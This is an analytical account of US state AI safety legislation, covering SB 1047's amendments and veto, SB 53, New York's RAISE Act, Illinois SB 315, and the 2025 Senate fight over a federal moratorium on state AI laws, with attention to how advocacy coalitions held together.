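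Few AI ethics and rights groups were among SB 1047's prominent supporters, perhaps partly because they had other bills to work on. The legislature was considering about fifty on AI. One of these, AB 2930, would have required companies to show that their automated decisions were not discriminatory. Because California put the safety and ethics camps' demands into separate bills, a group that cared about discrimination lost nothing directly if SB 1047 failed. The EU had put both camps' demands into one law, so each had some interest in the whole law.

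### The August amendments

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made specific amendments. No other large opponent made such an offer. Anthropic accepted what it called the "safety core", which required companies to have safety plans, tell the truth about them and have a reason to make them work. It objected to the state judging those plans before anything had gone wrong, arguing that nobody yet knew which measures were best. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and it still turned out to be ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product.

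Anthropic's letter proposed deterrence instead. Each company would choose its own precautions but would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short. Anthropic argued that a court would not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on it, because the manufacturer could not have prevented that use, whereas AI developers can train a model to refuse to help.

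On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with many of these changes.

| Subject | Before August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division, under a board | No division; a board and an existing state agency |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly compliance filing | Certified under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement to the Attorney General |
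| Legal action before any harm | Large penalties possible | Narrower, mainly court orders |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Responsibility for a fine-tuned model | Passes to whoever uses enough computing power | Stays with the original developer if fine-tuning costs under $10 million |

Most of these changes favoured developers, but the earlier audits did not. Lofgren and Eshoo also praised new requirements for public reporting.

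Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. The bill kept the identity checks for cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline (Anthropic had wanted 15 days) and the broad whistleblower protections. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". It gave Newsom a list of pros and cons and did not ask him to sign, so Astral Codex Ten overstates Anthropic's position when it describes this as coming out in support. Anthropic had promised support only if the legislature made every change, and had said it might or might not support the bill if only some were made.

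The same changes disappointed people who had wanted a stricter law. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for companies to disclose their AI training data. They had admired the original bill even though it did not cover that issue. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog", and they compared the amended bill to a law that lets the state sue an oil company over its safety practices only after a spill.

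How fair this is depends on what the Attorney General could still do before a disaster. Eleveld and Jaisimha thought the Attorney General could do nothing, and Consumer Watchdog agreed. Anthropic complained that the Attorney General kept "broad authority" to enforce the whole bill through injunctions, including before any harm. Anthropic's reading is more convincing because it was admitting that it had failed to get this power removed. The critics were still right that the state had lost its main financial threat against a careless developer that had not yet caused harm. Penalties after the harm are also the weakest deterrent for the disasters the bill was about, because a company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

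### Whether the amendments paid

No sponsor dropped out over the amendments. Consumer Watchdog called the bill watered down in the same article that linked to its letter of support. Even the Transparency Coalition hoped that the bill, if it passed, would be something to build on. This fits the prediction that a coalition loses few members when it concedes on penalties and agencies. The Transparency Coalition came closest to being an exception, and its founders arguably saw enforcement as part of the policy core.

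The amendments also gained little. Anthropic moved from opposition to qualified approval, so supporters could cite a leading developer against the claim that no company could comply. But Anthropic had also hoped that a narrower bill would attract "a wider range of stakeholders", and the main opponents did not change their position. OpenAI sent its letter about federal rules after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on 23 August, said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. Anthropic could reply that the legislature had adopted only half of its proposal, and it blamed supporters for ignoring the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

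Opponents who object to any state law on the subject have no reason to accept a milder one. The Chamber wanted a national approach, and Lofgren and Eshoo thought California should defer to Congress. Changing the penalties could win over only people who objected to the penalties, who seem to have been few, although private negotiations may have softened some legislators' opposition without their ever saying so.

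The amendments may also have saved the bill from dying in committee. The Appropriations Committee approved the amended text by 11 votes to 3, but nobody can say how it would have voted on the earlier version.

### The votes and the polls

Accounts of the floor votes differ. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), shows that the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. That evening, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported 41 to 9, probably because members can add or change votes after the first count. Forty-one is the smallest possible majority in the 80-seat Assembly, which explains why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill "squeaked by". Astral Codex Ten later gave the vote as 49 to 15. The Senate had passed an earlier version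 by 32 to 1 in May. It accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August, by 30 to 9 according to the bill history that FastDemocracy reproduces, or 29 to 9 according to Wiener's press release.

Opposition in the Senate therefore grew from one vote to nine over the summer, even though the bill became milder. The public campaign against the bill had barely begun in May, so this increase is probably the best measure of its effect. In the Assembly, seven of the 16 votes against came from Democrats, and only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted in favour. Another 13 members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote on the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

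Both sides also commissioned polls. Astral Codex Ten accuses opponents of publishing a slanted one, and parodies its question as whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would devastate innovation and create a giant bureaucracy. Supporters and opponents then worked out a fairer wording together, and in a poll that used it, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support from Democrats, Republicans and technology workers. The joint wording makes this figure more credible than either side's own polling. But most people have no settled view of a bill about training compute, and those who support one when a pollster describes it may not remember it at the next election, so Newsom could probably veto the bill without many voters holding it against him.

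### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom said he shared the bill's aims but disagreed with its design. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten calls this a pretext and says that nobody opposed the bill for regulating too few models. Most opponents did want less regulation, and Newsom proposed no stricter bill. But the objection had a real basis, since the Assembly committee had itself written that a model below the threshold might one day be able to cause critical harm. The committee's June amendments let the state adjust the computing threshold but left changes to the $100 million threshold to future legislation.

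Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, also blame the bill's design, but for a different reason. They argue that the bill became "a lightning rod" partly because its first version contained extras such as perjury penalties, and legal language that alarmed open-source developers. The legislature had removed or softened much of this by August. By then opponents had spent months warning that developers could go to jail, and people who heard the warning may not have heard about the amendment.

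Many supporters attribute Newsom's veto to industry pressure. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. It also names the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. These connections show that opponents had access to Newsom, but not what he would have done without that access, and the sources are anonymous supporters of the bill.

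Governor Gavin Newsom also had his own reasons to be cautious. In his veto message, he noted that California is home to most of the world's leading AI companies, and a governor gets the blame if an industry leaves. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill, so a veto would not look like a favour to Republicans or to one company. Newsom also had less risky ways to show concern about AI. He signed several smaller AI bills in September 2024, and on the day he vetoed SB 1047 he announced a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on new rules.

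The coalition is harder to blame. It had majorities in both chambers and in the fairest poll, and no important member defected, but it lacked influence over Governor Newsom. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the coalition's opponents had been building political relationships for decades, longer than the safety movement had existed. SAG-AFTRA had such relationships, but it joined near the end and the bill was not its main concern. A union or civil-rights federation that treated the bill as a priority from February might have made it harder to veto. Economic Security California Action was the only sponsor from the labor and civil-rights side of politics.

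The research on lobbying found that diverse coalitions succeed more often on issues that attract many lobbyists. SB 1047 attracted a great many, and its coalition got the bill through the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. One case doesn't refute an average, but this one suggests that diversity helps less with a governor than with a legislature. Legislators answer to different voters and donors, so a diverse coalition can persuade more of them. A governor decides alone whether to veto a bill, and may care most about the few interests missing from the coalition.

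Later events partly support the explanation that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because of its design. In 2025, after his experts reported, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. Anthropic endorsed it, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047. If Newsom had refused to regulate the industry at all, he would have vetoed SB 53 too. But the companies also disliked SB 53 less, so his signing it cannot show whether he cared about the design itself or about how strongly the industry objected to it.

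If Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers would have faced binding duties and yearly outside audits. No American law then imposed either on frontier models. As Anthropic pointed out, developers would not have had to follow the auditors' recommendations. They also would not have needed outside approval to release a model. The Attorney General could have sued to stop a release, but only if the state learned of the danger in time.

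Some supporters concluded that the bill had been too narrow and its coalition too small. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about extinction should join "a popular front" for a much larger bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics groups. Ball urged them not to, and suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. The left had become a more plausible partner than a year earlier. The socialist magazine Jacobin had described the fight over the bill as "capitalism versus humanity", with the safety groups on humanity's side. According to Astral Codex Ten, the campaign had helped by showing that people who feared extinction would oppose large technology companies, which many on the left had doubted.

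## The state laws that followed: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that borrow much of SB 53's text, and comparing them with SB 53 can show whether advocates who settled for less in California later won more elsewhere.

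| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it | RAISE Act after the governor's changes | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
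| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine for later violations | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

### SB 53 and the governor's experts

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and Jennifer Chayes (a dean at the University of California, Berkeley) led the working group that Newsom had announced with his veto. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), has chapters on transparency, reporting harmful events and which developers a law should cover. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines.

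Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to carry out this advice, and his office also described it as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. This would make it awkward for companies to call the duties unworkable and for Newsom to reject the advice of experts he had chosen. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* gave Newsom's link to the report as one reason to expect him to sign.

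SB 53's main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and leave safety staff free to report dangers. The state sets no standard for the framework, so a company is bound mainly by its own promises. The law does not ban dangerous releases or require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models.

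Legislators weakened even this smaller bill before it passed. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Amendments in September removed them, although the working group had recommended third-party assessment. The committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists a dozen other concessions to the bill's opponents. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the bill's full requirements. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

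A less noticeable concession may matter more for safety. The July text required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the final text requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before the thief had used the model would have no duty to report it, even though a warning would be most useful then.

### Who moved in California

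Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, endorsed SB 53. It still saw gaps in the computing threshold and wanted more detailed testing requirements, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality". The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet went from opposing SB 1047 outright to opposing SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. OpenAI had complained before the September amendments that regulation would stifle innovation, but TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* observed that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be "at war" with Wiener's bill.

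All three sponsors were still on the committee's list after the September amendments, along with many civil-society organisations, unions and safety groups, though the committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions. Neither the loss of the audits nor a clause that stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models caused a visible break in the coalition. The clause was preemption on a small scale, and it took away a power that local governments had little record of using.

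The votes suggest that the concessions changed fewer minds in the legislature than one might expect. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. SB 53 had 11 more supporters in the Assembly than SB 1047, enough in principle to override a veto, but no more in the Senate. The outcome changed because Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

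### New York's RAISE Act

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. When Bores introduced it, he said AI laboratories needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. An early Senate version covered all four requirements and also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

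The bill lost its audits and employee protections before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office argued that existing labour law already provided most of those employee protections. The release ban and fines of up to $30 million stayed. This version passed the Assembly by 119 to 22 and the Senate by 58 to 1 in June 2025. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) called it "insufficient on its own" but strongly supported it. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, called it an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

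Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act. A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature passes a second bill with agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists had argued for uniform rules across states. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState says she reportedly threatened a veto if the legislature refused.

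Gounardes and Bores won some of it back. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the final bargaining, including the wording of a clause that requires developers to explain how they "handle" risks, where California's law uses "approach". New York also kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers' fees, that can write further rules. The rulemaking power could be the most valuable of these gains, because the office could demand more information from developers without a new law.

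But the sponsors lost the release ban and most of the fines. The law also now identifies large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing power. City & State points out that this leaves out well-funded start-ups that sell little, as well as some Chinese companies. Developers in New York must report incidents sooner than in California, but they have to report far fewer than the legislature had voted for. The legislature's version had covered thefts of model weights and failures of safety controls if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition, under which most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt.

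Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. Bores said the sponsors had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and the final law is indeed somewhat stronger than California's. But SB 53 had also weakened it, by giving the governor and the industry a ready-made alternative that a Democratic state had already accepted. Opponents can start negotiations in one state from what advocates conceded in another.

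Neither City & State nor MultiState mentions any supporter who abandoned the RAISE Act over these changes. The sponsors' alternative was probably a veto, and the weaker law took nothing from any of their allies, so the two-issue model predicts no split. The Senate passed the promised amendments by 58 to 1, and Hochul signed them in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The stronger bill had passed by the same margin.

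### Illinois adds the audit

Illinois' SB 315, by Democrats Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech, combines California's framework with New York's reporting deadline and fines. It also adds the yearly outside audits that both states had dropped. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an independent auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. The auditor describes each failure and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must send the state a redacted copy and publish it with a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*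 (2026) adds that the law requires screening for conflicts of interest, which matters because the developer hires the auditor.

The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether a model is safe to release. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said a company could do everything its framework says and still release something risky. "This is a huge step forward, but I think there's more we can do," he said in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) warns that auditors cannot check vague commitments, such as a statement that a company "may also solicit external expert input". The law may encourage such wording, since a company can fail an audit only on a promise specific enough to test. Publishing the frameworks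 partly counters this, because outsiders can compare them and criticise the evasive ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, while NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The trade groups argued that audits were premature without certified auditors or agreed standards. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still thought the federal government was well placed to lead, but that aligned laws in the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI had given much the same reason, a wish for consistent rules, when it opposed SB 1047.

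SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but developers in Illinois do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. Six months later, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported no sign that the department had sued any state. Congress is the greater threat to these laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the first Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden all three. A federal law like that could end the Illinois audit requirement before any audit has been carried out.

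### Better judgement or smaller demands

One explanation for these laws is that advocates learned from SB 1047 to ask for what could pass. Another is that the bills passed simply because they required less. Both fit SB 53, but only the first implies that advocates should later have recovered some of what they gave up, since they would have chosen a modest bill as a first step.

The later state laws recovered part of what had been lost. Audits returned in Illinois, the reporting deadline went back to 72 hours, and fines for repeated violations rose to $3 million. These changes make it easier to find out what companies do, but no state has restored the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, the duty to build in a way to shut a model down, or fines that grow with the model's cost.

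Wiener scaled back his demands more than other advocates did. Nine months after Newsom's veto, New York's sponsors got a bill through the legislature with a release ban and fines of up to $30 million. Safety groups and their allies in the legislatures also kept asking for audits, which were in SB 1047, the July version of SB 53 and the first RAISE Act, and became law on the fourth attempt. Advocates changed their response to cuts more than they changed their demands. When a governor or an opponent cut their bill, they accepted the smaller law and tried to pass the missing part in another state.

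It is also doubtful that legislators wanted weaker bills. New York's Senate passed the strong and weak versions of the RAISE Act by the same margin, although the weak version came as chapter amendments, and senators voting on those are mostly honouring a deal already made. California's Senate supported SB 53 no more strongly than SB 1047. The concessions mattered most to two governors, each of whom could have stopped a bill alone. In Illinois, where the governor was willing to sign, a bill stronger than SB 53 passed almost without opposition, so a coalition does not always lose support by seeking a stronger bill.

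Illinois is an imperfect test, however. By 2026 the largest developers already had to follow SB 53 and were preparing for the RAISE Act, so audits were the only large new burden in SB 315. The technology had also become more alarming. Didech cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had said was too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. Pritzker also did not govern the state where most of the leading AI companies are based. A better test would be whether California or New York adds audits to its existing law under the governor who signed the weaker version. As of July 2026, neither state required audits.

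SB 1047 may also have helped, since its veto led to the report that gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53. People often praised SB 53 by comparing it with SB 1047. If Wiener had introduced SB 53 first, opponents might have treated it as the extreme proposal and bargained it down further. This can't be tested, but the sequence is a reason to doubt that advocates would have done better by starting with a more modest bill.

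The compromises also left some allies with little. AP reports that state lawmakers retreated from broader bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or derailed them. The California, New York and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hiring system that unfairly rejects thousands of people does not meet that definition. Unions and civil-society groups lost nothing by supporting SB 53, but they gained mostly protection against the dangers that safety groups put first.

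## The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025

Three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Congress came close to withholding money from states that enforced laws like it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee then added a ten-year ban to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts.

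Few people noticed the ban at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in the House without knowing that its 940 pages contained the ban, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. On 3 June she announced that she would vote against the final version unless the Senate removed the ban, and the Republican majority in the House was small enough for her vote to matter.

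Supporters of the ban counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and feared that a patchwork of laws would help China catch up. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) lists technology companies, venture capitalists, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, among the supporters.

### The funding condition

The Senate was considering the package under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass by a simple majority but limits it to budget matters. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition on federal money. A state that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop regulating AI for ten years. In June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation allows, accepted this version. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*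 reports that Cruz's committee had first specified that the condition would not apply to all of the roughly $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband.

The ban was now nominally voluntary. The new fund averaged $10 million per state, which California or New York could easily have done without. But Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the older money was also at risk, because Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money and its condition, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Cruz denied this.

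The dispute gave senators from rural states a reason to worry about the ban even if they had no interest in AI. How much the campaign achieved also depends on who was right. If Cruz was right, California could have turned down the money and passed SB 53 anyway.

### The parts of the alliance

The governors, attorneys general and state legislators who objected to the ban were defending their own powers. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a letter against it from 17 Republican governors. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the governors praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". A Republican senator could therefore oppose the ban without seeming to oppose the president. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and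 would not meet again for two years, so it could not quickly repair any damage the ban did.

The Markup (2025) names the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the ban's opponents. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also opposed it. So did the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 workers and feared for jobs in ports and warehouses. Songwriters of North America wanted legal protection against imitation. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. According to PBS, she wrote that the ban would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

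AI safety groups did much of the organising. Encode and ARI were among the four groups at the head of a letter that more than 130 organisations sent to the Senate on 30 June. Other signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the NAACP, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies. The letter was about children, artists and consumers, and did not mention catastrophic risk. *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, ARI's victory statement by MacKenzie, had the same emphasis. This was sensible in a campaign to stop a bill, because the most persuasive objections were the ones undecided senators already shared.

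The populist right brought its own audience to the issue. Steve Bannon urges listeners of his daily show, *War Room*, to call Republican politicians. His ally Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, told Nguyen that 3,000 people contacted their senators' offices a total of 9,000 times on the last day of the campaign. This is Davis's own count, but even far fewer contacts would have been noticeable on an issue that most voters had never heard of.

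### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was an early opponent of the ban. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. In late June she privately offered Cruz a proposal for a much weaker moratorium, which Axios (2025) obtained. On Sunday 29 June the two senators agreed on a stricter version than she had proposed.

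| | Senate text before the deal | Blackburn's private offer | Blackburn–Cruz deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Existing state AI laws | Not exempt as a group | Exempt | Not exempt as a group |
| Children's online safety laws | Exempt if generally applicable | Exempt | Exempt if they pass a burden test |
| ELVIS Act | Exempt if generally applicable | Exempt | Exempt if it passes a burden test |
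| Ordinary civil claims, such as negligence | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if they pass a burden test |
| New laws on frontier models | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

A "generally applicable" law, such as a fraud law, treats AI like anything else. The deal listed laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses as examples, but exempted them only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

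Late that evening, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis of this phrase. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so AI companies would bear nearly all of its burden. The act would probably fail the test that was supposed to protect it. The list of exempt laws ended with "common law", the rules judges have built up through past decisions, and a comma between this term and the burden test suggested that the test applied to everything on the list. If the test had applied only to common law, the ELVIS Act would have been safe.

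Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favoured the ban, thought instead that the longer list made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. A court might have agreed with him, but Arnold and Bullock thought companies could probably sue over the question, and Tennessee would then have had to defend its law.

The deal, which included an exemption written for one senator, also hurt groups it was not meant to affect. Under the earlier text, people could still sue an AI company under long-standing rules on negligence or fraud. The new text would have subjected those rules to the burden test as well, which gave unions a new reason to object. The AFL-CIO called the new version "dangerously worse" than the old one, even though it would last half as long, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation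 Bill*.

Blackburn may have had another reason to accept the deal. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on social media. If so, she expected a benefit from the deal that did not appear in its text.

### The last day

On Monday morning, nearly everyone in Washington thought the ban would pass. Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of his show. He told Bannon the compromise was "actually worse than the original", and they spent the day attacking it on air. Off air, Bannon called Blackburn and offered to support her if she withdrew from the compromise. Davis pressed Trump's staff to keep the president quiet.

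Advocacy groups meanwhile took Arnold and Bullock's analysis to Senate leaders. The people the deal was supposed to satisfy were publicly rejecting it. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written it "without our input", and Songwriters of North America said it was still far too friendly to the technology industry.

At about eight that evening, Blackburn withdrew her support, saying in a statement reported by Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". An hour later, she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole provision.

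Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also said the two men's account was basically right. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer gives much of the credit to Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bannon and Davis were making the lawyers' argument when they told viewers that the deal had a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and creators. The legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and *War Room* made it safer for her to do so. On the Senate floor she cited "problems with the language", but a senator would probably rather blame the drafting than admit to pressure from a podcast.

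### Exempting some allies' issues

Cruz's deal separated one senator from the opposition for about a day. It does not seem to have won over any of the main groups, but that is weak evidence of their loyalty to one another, because none of them was offered what it wanted. A songwriter, for example, could reject the deal for purely selfish reasons, since the ELVIS Act was still at risk.

Blackburn's private offer would have been a harder test of the alliance. It clearly exempted the ELVIS Act and children's safety laws, and would have lasted only two years. If Cruz had accepted it, the songwriters and parents would have had to decide whether to keep fighting mainly for other people's laws. Some probably would have, because they also wanted states to be able to pass new laws as AI changed. But others might have accepted the exemption and stopped campaigning, which would have narrowed the alliance.

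However, a sponsor can't exempt everyone, because each exemption leaves companies facing more of the state laws they wanted to escape. A ban that satisfied every member of the alliance would have done little for the industry. The burden test may have been an attempt to offer exemptions without weakening the ban, or it may have been drafted in a hurry, since the senators reached their agreement over a weekend.

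The safety groups had the most to fear from carve-outs, because none of the three versions in the table exempted new laws on frontier models. No state had yet enacted such a law. SB 53 was still before California's legislature, and New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision. Governors and attorneys general so far had no frontier-model law to defend, and parents and musicians had joined the campaign for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

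Transformer argues from this that a moratorium on only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. This is a guess, but a plausible one. Even if every Democrat had voted to remove the narrower ban, along with Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, the most committed Republican opponents, they would have been two votes short of a Senate majority. Some Democrats might also have supported it, as Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren had opposed SB 1047. Transformer therefore describes the result as a victory more for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety.

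### What the 99–1 vote measured

The Senate voted after four in the morning on 1 July. Before Blackburn changed her mind, opponents of the ban could count on 49 votes, from the 47 Democrats and independents plus Hawley and Paul. She brought the total to 50, but a tie would not have been enough. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) shows that another amendment failed 50 to 50 that night. Susan Collins of Maine then co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment, bringing the total to 51. Woolf also names Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican rebels. Real opposition to the ban may therefore have been only a vote or two above a majority.

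Most of the other Republicans had been waiting for Trump to take a position. According to the Nashville radio station WPLN, Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" in a conversation that night. Supporters expected a public endorsement at one in the morning, but it never came. Without it, Republicans who voted to keep the ban would have been going against the wishes of Republican governors to defend a provision that was about to lose.

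Cruz suggested a voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote, Axios reported. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, then voted to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The 99 senators who voted to remove it included Cruz and dozens of other Republicans who had been ready to pass a five-year ban the day before.

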